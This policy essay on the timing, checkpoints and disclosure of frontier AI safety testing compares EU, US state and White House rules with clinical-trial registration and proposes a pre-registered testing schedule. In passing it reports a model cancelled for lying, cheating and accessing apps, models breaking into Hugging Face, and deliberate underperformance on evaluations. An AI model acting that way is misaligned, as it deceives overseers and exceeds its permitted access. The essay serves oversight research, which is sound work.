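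OpenAI deserves credit for the decision. The tests came before the release, and the company acted on them despite good commercial reasons to go ahead. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model was supposed to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. Customers would have paid for that ability, but it also makes a model that exceeds its instructions more dangerous.

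A model that never launches can easily go without a system card. The news reports leave out how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, what rate OpenAI would have accepted and how the model scored on tests of dangerous abilities. Readers therefore can't compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, or judge how strict OpenAI's standard was. They also don't learn whether staff had used the model or would keep using it. This information matters even for a model that never ships, because Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

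Leaving out cancelled models also distorts the wider record. Suppose a company tests ten models, releases eight and cancels two because of the results. If it publishes cards only for the eight, readers see only passes and may reasonably suspect that no model could fail the test. The full record would show that the company cancelled one model in five because of the results. Unlike a drug company that hides its failed trials, an AI developer that publishes cards only for its releases may make its safety process look weaker than it is.

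Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview that a company can publish a full card for a model it doesn't release to the public. That card is roughly 240 pages long, but a report on a cancelled model could be much shorter. A few pages with the dates, the versions tested, the failed tests and the extent of any internal use would provide most of the missing information, and OpenAI could leave out details that would help attackers.

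### Dated logs of tests and decisions

A company can publish many dates and still leave the order of events unclear. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had paused for safety reasons. Three weeks earlier, it had warned that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber ability, and four days after the restart, on 1 September, it announced that the model did. The announcement doesn't give the date OpenAI reached this conclusion, so readers can't tell whether the people who approved the restart already knew it. The order matters because the Critical threshold applies to development too. OpenAI says it restarted the run only after new safety and security requirements were in place, so the decision may have been right in either case.

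A dated log would settle such questions. For each test, the developer would record the checkpoint, the dates testing began and ended, and the date the decision-makers received the result. For each decision about training, internal use, outside access or release, the developer would record the date, the decision-makers and the results they had. Most of this information probably already exists in emails and meeting notes, so the extra work would be small.

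Suppose two companies each receive an outside evaluator's findings on 18 March and release a model on 7 April. The first company's leaders read the findings, then approve the release on 20 March. The second company's leaders approve it on 10 March and read the findings later, when customers already have a launch date. Both companies can truthfully write in their cards that an outside evaluator tested the model before release. Readers can tell only from the log that the second company approved the release before it had the findings.

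Publishing such a log as it is written would reveal launch plans, but a company could publish it with the system card, or give it to an outside evaluator if the model is cancelled. The company could also send the evaluator each entry on the day it is made, to show that nobody rewrote it later. The log could not prove that the leaders took a result seriously, since they might have received a worrying score and ignored it. That would be easier to judge if they had said in advance which result would make them delay.

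## What laws and codes already fix

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice already agree to keep something close to a dated log for the regulator, not the public. They must record their key decisions about risk and explain how they decided to go ahead with a model. California, New York and the White House have since introduced their own rules. None of these sets a full schedule for testing, and only the European ones place much limit on a developer's choice of date, checkpoint and stopping point.

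### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the duties in some other way. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

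The chapter requires a developer to run light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. These can be dates, amounts of training compute or moments when a new group of users gets access. The developer chooses its own trigger points, but must describe and justify them in a written framework that it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so it can reuse results from an earlier checkpoint if it can justify doing so.

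The chapter doesn't specify which checkpoint to test. Its definition of a model generally includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Testers should have access to a helpful-only version if one exists. The developer must give the AI Office all the relevant test results and show how scores compare across versions. A developer that tested five checkpoints would have to hand over all five scores, not just the lowest. But the AI Office might not notice if the developer left a sixth checkpoint untested.

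The chapter requires elicitation to be at least "state-of-the-art". Testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products, and minimise the risk that it underperforms on purpose. The chapter has no stopping rule, but it requires a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests missed, improvements after the test and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The developer must explain the margin to the AI Office, but the chapter gives no figure for it and doesn't clearly require the developer to choose one before seeing the scores.

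The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and testing methods, including time for design, debugging and analysis. The same guidance covers outside evaluators. The developer must involve them unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or an early search finds nobody qualified. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example, not a minimum, and other evaluators may have had longer.

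Suppose a developer plans its first launch under the code for Monday 30 March. Ignoring public holidays, testers who get 20 business days must start by 2 March. The developer must finalise its framework by 16 March and get it to the AI Office by 23 March. By then the tests are nearly over, so the framework can serve as a pre-registration only for later models, when its trigger points are already on file.

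The developer must give the AI Office a full report on the model by launch day. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report that explains why the developer is going ahead, and wait until 20 April for the rest. The developer must then update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable on the market, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is less than a month away. If the developer changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the change.

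The public sees much less, because the developer must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. When outside researchers study a released model under the code, the developer can't normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These are better terms than METR had in some of its reviews, when a company could veto publication.

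The chapter ties the report's deadline to market release, so it sets no deadline for a model that stays inside the company. The light tests at trigger points still apply to such a model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

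The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess dangerous abilities, how they use outside evaluators, and how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't specify when to test, which checkpoint to use, how hard to search for dangerous abilities, or how much time to give outside evaluators.

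The law is stricter about publication, requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new model. The summary can appear in a system card. "Deploying" means giving the model to any third party, including selected customers, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, as when METR tests it. If the law covers a model, its developer could no longer excuse a late card by calling the release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

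SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Officials could learn from them about a strong model that is never released, but the developer still decides how to test it.

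Because developers must follow their own frameworks, a company that promises in its framework to test the final checkpoint breaks the law if it doesn't. This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. But a promise is easy to change, since the company has 30 days after a material change to publish it with a justification. For example, a company that promised 28 days of elicitation could get a score it likes on day 14, cut the promise to 14 days and release the model. It could apparently publish the change four weeks later and still comply.

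New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, and requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The amended law closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It therefore probably leaves developers the same choices as California's law does and imposes a similar duty on internal use.

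Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules. The department might be able to add requirements on testing dates or checkpoints without a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

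### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

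Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

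These deadlines apply to setting up oversight, not to testing a particular model. A company could hire its auditor on time and still choose the date, checkpoint and stopping point of every test, unless the January standards cover those choices. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. Cotra's objection that auditors have no accepted standards is also relevant.

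The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called for its release in a coalition letter to the president. The public therefore could not tell whether it sets testing dates or specifies model versions.

### How the rules compare

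| | EU Code | California | New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Law since 1 January 2026 | Law from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Date of testing | Developer picks trigger points and files them; full assessment before market release | Developer's choice; results due by deployment | Probably as in California | No testing date reported |
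| Version tested | Developer's choice, but it must compare versions | Developer's choice | Probably as in California | No rule reported |
| Depth of elicitation | State of the art, at least equal to likely attackers | Developer's choice | Probably as in California | No rule reported |
| Time for outside evaluators | At least 20 business days, as guidance | No minimum | Probably as in California | No minimum reported; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
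| Internal use | Light tests at trigger points | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Probably as in California | Internal safety teams by 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Report due | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By deployment | Probably as in California | No deadline reported |
| Who sees the record | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Public, except for internal use | Public and state officials | No public record reported |
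| Who can enforce it | European Commission, through the AI Act | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Nobody |

California lets developers choose when to test, when to stop and which checkpoint to use, and New York and the accord appear to do the same. The EU Code also leaves these choices to developers, but restricts each one. It restricts timing the most, because developers have to file their trigger points. It leaves the stopping point largely open, because 20 business days of testing can include a lot of elicitation or very little.

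### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. To use these powers well, the AI Office needs people who can recognise weak elicitation. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

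California Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena demands evidence and is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

The investigation may have to rely on laws other than SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the break-in, and that the act's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Most incidents that developers must report under the act involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News) reports that Bonta has also joined a state senator in introducing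 a bill to slow AI development.

Even a clear violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum for a first violation and a $3 million maximum for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original version set these at $10 million and $30 million.

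### Should the law leave room for judgment?

Supporters of flexible duties argue that the science is too young for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that if governments act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, they leave society exposed. The report supports California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices, disclose evidence and let public bodies check their claims. Ziosi was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the EU chapter.

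The evidence on token budgets supports this argument. A legal cap of 10 million tokens per cyber test would have kept every model from completing AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, whereas a duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation would have required testers to raise the budget as methods improved.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says the code is harder to game because each detailed measure serves a general commitment to keep risk acceptable. A developer that gave its testers exactly 20 days but told them to do very little would therefore still fail to meet that commitment.

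Critics see flexibility as a concession to industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The critics are right about California when it comes to timing, stopping and checkpoint choice, because a developer that already published a system card on release day could comply without changing any of them.

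The case for flexibility is a much stronger argument against fixing a number in law than against requiring developers to file a plan. A government can require a developer to write down its own token budget and stopping rule before testing, and let it change them openly as methods improve. The EU already does this for trigger points. A filed plan would also make a flexible standard easier to enforce. The AI Office might have to repeat a developer's elicitation with better methods to show that it fell short of the state of the art, but it would need only the plan and the test records to show that the developer stopped on day 14 of a planned 28.

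## What fixed rules have achieved in clinical trials and model reports

A filed plan helps only if researchers follow it, or if somebody notices when they don't. Medical researchers have filed plans in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. Positive results became much rarer in some kinds of trial after registration began, though other changes may explain part of the fall. Many researchers also departed from their plans without saying so, or missed the legal deadline for reporting results, usually without any penalty.

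### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

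Registration could have caused this fall by stopping researchers from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the data. Seven of the earlier papers named no primary outcome, while every later paper named one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those findings as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. The range depends on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome were among the 12.

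Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. The later trials did not compare drugs with tougher alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry funding was also an unlikely cause, because it should make trials more likely to find a benefit. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall.

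The dates are another reason for doubt. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, so many probably registered after they had begun to enrol patients. Registration may still have fixed their outcomes before anyone knew the results, but that is a weaker safeguard than the rule medical journals now apply.

A broader sample of trials shows a smaller difference. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The rate was also 64% among trials that registered before they began measuring the primary outcome, so registering early rather than late made no visible difference. Researchers who never register may also run weaker trials in other ways. Registration probably explains some of the fall in the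 heart trials, but how much is unknown.

AI developers should adopt both the dated registry entry and the named primary outcome from clinical trials. Those 12 heart trials could still have claimed success if their registry entries had only listed every measurement.

### Trials that stopped early

Stopping rules have done less to keep results accurate. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and did not stop early. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined found no significant benefit.

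The gap was widest when a trial stopped after few events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The last column shows the typical result of a stopped trial if the relative risk in the other trials were 0.80, a 20% reduction.

| Events when the trial stopped | Stopped trials' relative risk as a multiple of the others' | Typical report if the others found 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 0.30 (70% reduction) |
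| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 0.52 (48% reduction) |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 0.70 (30% reduction) |

In 69 of the 91 stopped trials, the researchers had written a stopping rule in advance. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a rule made no significant difference to the size of the gap.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison in letters to the journal. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) pointed out that trials stop early because their results are good. They argued that sorting trials by whether they stopped early is like moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards. Steven Goodman and two colleagues added that the gap would appear even if trials were right on average, since trials whose results look better by chance stop and the others continue. Schou and Marschner (2011) support part of this objection in *Biases in clinical trials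 with sequential monitoring*. They found that leaving out the stopped trials makes a treatment look worse than it is, while averaging all the trials gives the right answer.

The critics are right that 0.71 probably exaggerates the problem. Bassler's team replied that the figure was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. A simulation avoids the argument over which trials to compare, because the researchers set the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and found that the true benefit was about two thirds of the observed benefit in typical trials that stopped early.

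When Liu and Garrison raised the threshold for stopping a trial from 2 standard errors to 3, the typical overstatement of the benefit fell only from 15.7 to 14.5 percentage points. Waiting for more data reduced it much more, and they estimated that a trial needs about 250 events to keep the overstatement below 5 points. Thresholds like those of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming limit false positives, but they don't make the reported size of the benefit accurate.

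Ending elicitation at a low score is closer to stopping a trial for futility. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* warns that trials stopped for futility can substantially underestimate a treatment's effect, even though the average bias across all trials is often small. This evidence supports requiring a minimum amount of testing in any formal stopping rule, so that testers cannot stop at a low score after very little work.

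Readers also need to know that a rule existed. Liu and Garrison describe an earlier review of 143 trials that stopped early. In 28 of them, the researchers did not use a stricter threshold for the early look, and in another 28 they did not describe how they monitored the data or state a threshold set in advance.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared registered plans with published results for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, under which papers should report every planned outcome and declare any change. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without declaring them as new.

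Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online |

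Editors at the *New England Journal* wrote that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. That comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals that rejected every letter said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although their papers included unplanned ones. The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices. But CONSORT already allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change, and across the five journals researchers disclosed only 14% of the new outcomes.

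Some of these changes may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each one misled readers, but they cite an earlier review in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials. They also added two outcomes to their own study after it began and said so in the paper, as required by the rule they were enforcing.

Outsiders could detect the changes because the plans were public, but they could not correct the papers. Whoever holds a developer's plan would therefore need the right to publish a list of departures from it without the developer's agreement.

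### Results that missed a legal deadline

Sponsors have missed the US legal deadline for posting trial results more often than they have met it. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for 964 (23%), and had posted none for the remaining 1,523.

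The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine. An FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance. A high maximum fine has little effect if nobody expects to pay it, and AI laws that rely on fines could have the same problem.

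After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. Leading AI developers are large companies with legal staff, so they might meet a clear deadline more reliably than the average trial sponsor.

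Even an unenforced law may have some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report results had none on that registry, and the US law covered almost none of these trials. However, the universities may have published results elsewhere, so comparing these trials with those the law covered probably makes the law look more effective than it was.

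DeVito and colleagues also built a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. They could do this only because regulators had specified which trials the law covered and when each result was due. Those details took effect ten years after Congress passed the law, and until then researchers who tried to measure compliance had mistakenly included trials the law didn't cover. Vague AI rules would cause the same problem. For example, outsiders can't list overdue reports on "significantly more capable" models if the developer alone decides which models qualify.

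### Three model reports scored against STREAM

Without a public registry of AI test plans, outsiders can examine only what developers choose to report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they had all helped write. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before the group settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

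Of the 23 criteria counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one o3 test and 8 of 22 on another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The criteria that no report met included fully describing elicitation and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but they wanted it to say how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating.

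One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test in an easier format, where the model picks a single correct answer. A reader of that report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known of that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

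Google's Gemini report left out human scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and came close on the other three. The virology comparison unfairly favored the model because the experts had taken the test in the harder format.

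All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether developers follow the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. But *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of company disclosure, fell from 58 to 40.

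Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers that test language models suggests that poor reporting doesn't require a commercial motive. Only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test, and 21% of the papers on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Academics usually gain nothing by hiding such details, and a form with required fields would probably catch most of the omissions.

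### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

By July 2024, ClinicalTrials.gov held records of more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. By contrast, the EU code's safety duties may apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few developers, researchers may never be able to measure the effect of a fixed schedule the way Kaplan and Irvin tried to measure the effect of registration. Suppose a schedule cut the share of models that pass a dangerous-capability test from 60% to 40%. Researchers would need roughly 100 models before the change and 100 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a detected difference would be hard to interpret, because more models will cross the thresholds anyway as AI improves.

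The small number of important system cards does make checking them easier. Suppose developers published 50 a year and each took 35 hours to compare with its plan, five times as long as the slowest trial in COMPare. One person could then check them all in about a working year.

Models also change much faster than drugs. Bassler and colleagues had nearly seven comparison trials for every question, some of them decades old, because doctors still wanted to know whether the same treatments worked. Few people will keep retesting a model after its successor arrives, so an error in the original result may never be found. A one-year deadline for posting results would also be of little use. Sponsors in DeVito and colleagues' study took a median of 424 days to post results, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart. At that pace, six newer models would come out before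 the first model's results appeared.

Secrecy is the hardest difference between clinical trials and AI evaluations to overcome. Goldacre's and DeVito's teams didn't need permission to check trial plans and deadlines because these were public. If a developer files its bioweapons test plan confidentially, only the body that holds the plan can compare it with the results, and that body may be as reluctant to act as the FDA or the journals were. However, a developer could keep the test questions confidential and publish the plan's dates, checkpoints and token budgets, which are much less useful to an attacker. Outsiders could then at least check whether testing ended on the planned day.

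## A fixed schedule for model testing, step by step

The schedule below combines rules from clinical trials, the EU code and AI evaluators. No developer follows it, and its numbers are only illustrative. A company would file a plan for each major model before the first scored run, then follow it until the model is released or cancelled.

| Element | Rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
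| Plan | An outside body receives a dated copy before the first scored run | Trial registration |
| Triggers | Test before internal use, at the release candidate, after major later training and every six months | EU code; outside reviews on a calendar |
| Checkpoint | Test the version people will use and its helpful-only version; the higher score counts | Anthropic's highest-score rule |
| Stopping point | Spend a minimum budget, then continue to a plateau | Adaptive trials; AISI's research on token budgets |
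| Outside evaluators | Give them at least 20 business days | EU code |
| Log | Record every run, including failed and discarded ones | The proposal that Chatbot Arena publish every score |
| Amendments | Date each change and give the reason and the scores already known | CONSORT |
| Publication | Publish by a deadline, even if the model never ships | US law on trial results |

### Open and sealed parts of the plan

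The open part of the plan includes what a pre-registration usually does, plus the dates, the checkpoint rule, the token budget and the stopping rule. Hazardous material, such as the questions in a bioweapons test, goes into a sealed part.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues already has a similar arrangement for results. A developer can leave hazardous details out of its public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report.

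On day 0, the company would give both parts of the plan to such a body and publish only a cryptographic hash of each, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about the launch date or the tests. At release, the company would publish the open part, and anyone could recalculate its hash to check that the text hadn't changed since day 0. The outside body would check the sealed part's hash in the same way, compare that part with the tests the company ran, and publish a list of departures from it.

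Before testing starts, the two sides need to agree on the right to publish that list. The body holding a sealed plan can't accept a company veto like the one over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It needs at least as much freedom to disclose redactions as METR had by November. It also needs specialists to judge whether the plan is good, because a hash can only prove the plan's age.

### Choosing the triggers

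Many AI rules use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need attention. This is convenient because a company knows the figure early and can't easily dispute it. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law covers only models above that figure, so if it counts operations as Kaplan does, it doesn't cover most of the year's Claude models.

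The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more compute. A compute trigger might therefore catch the strongest models but miss others that also need testing. Lowering the trigger would help until better training methods made the new level obsolete too.

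Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan replied that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. A lower loss normally indicates a stronger model, but GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

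Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He was discussing limits on development, but the same trick would let a company avoid a test. 凤凰网 reports that he would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get as much attention as model performance.

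The schedule relies mainly on recorded events, such as the first day staff use a model, rather than on scores, which a company can influence. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. That wait would leave time for tests, and the schedule would extend it to all staff use.

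Some tests can run after those 14 days. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so tests for it can wait. Deception, independent action and abilities that would attract sophisticated thieves can be dangerous while the model is still inside the company, so tests for them come first.

During later training, the company would run a quick benchmark of 1,000 questions on every saved checkpoint. A gain of 0.03 or more over the last fully tested version would trigger a new round of full testing. If both versions score around 0.70 and their errors are independent, chance alone would trigger a round about 7% of the time, and a true gain of 0.05 would trigger one about 84% of the time. A false alarm would mean some unnecessary testing, but a missed gain could lead the company to release a model with an untested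 ability.

The six-monthly rounds cover everything in use at the company. They follow METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), in which METR plans to periodically assess each company as a whole instead of a single model. They also suit threat simulations, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests running periodically and applying to similar models.

### How much access evaluators need

An evaluator can learn little in twenty business days if they can only send questions to a model that refuses to answer. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

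| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its reasoning, use a helpful-only version and switch off filters | The model's standing instructions, an outline of its training data and internal results, and details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
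| AL2 | Fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its answers | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Full internal reports and test transcripts | More than 20 business days | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The schedule uses AL2 for major models, which Charnock and colleagues call "clearly within reach" for companies today. Fine-tuning helps evaluators get past refusals and draw out hidden abilities. With the probabilities behind the answers, evaluators can get more precise results from fewer runs, which partly makes up for a short testing window. AL3 would be even better for detecting deliberate underperformance, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

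More access makes leaks more likely. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the company's servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically, and limiting each person to the information they need. They also warn that the model may change so much during the 20 days that evaluators end up assessing the wrong version. The schedule therefore gives evaluators ten more business days with any later checkpoint that triggers a new round.

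*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes METR's access at Anthropic, which goes beyond this scale because it includes internal systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. An evaluator inside the company could watch the runs as they happen and confirm that the run log is complete.

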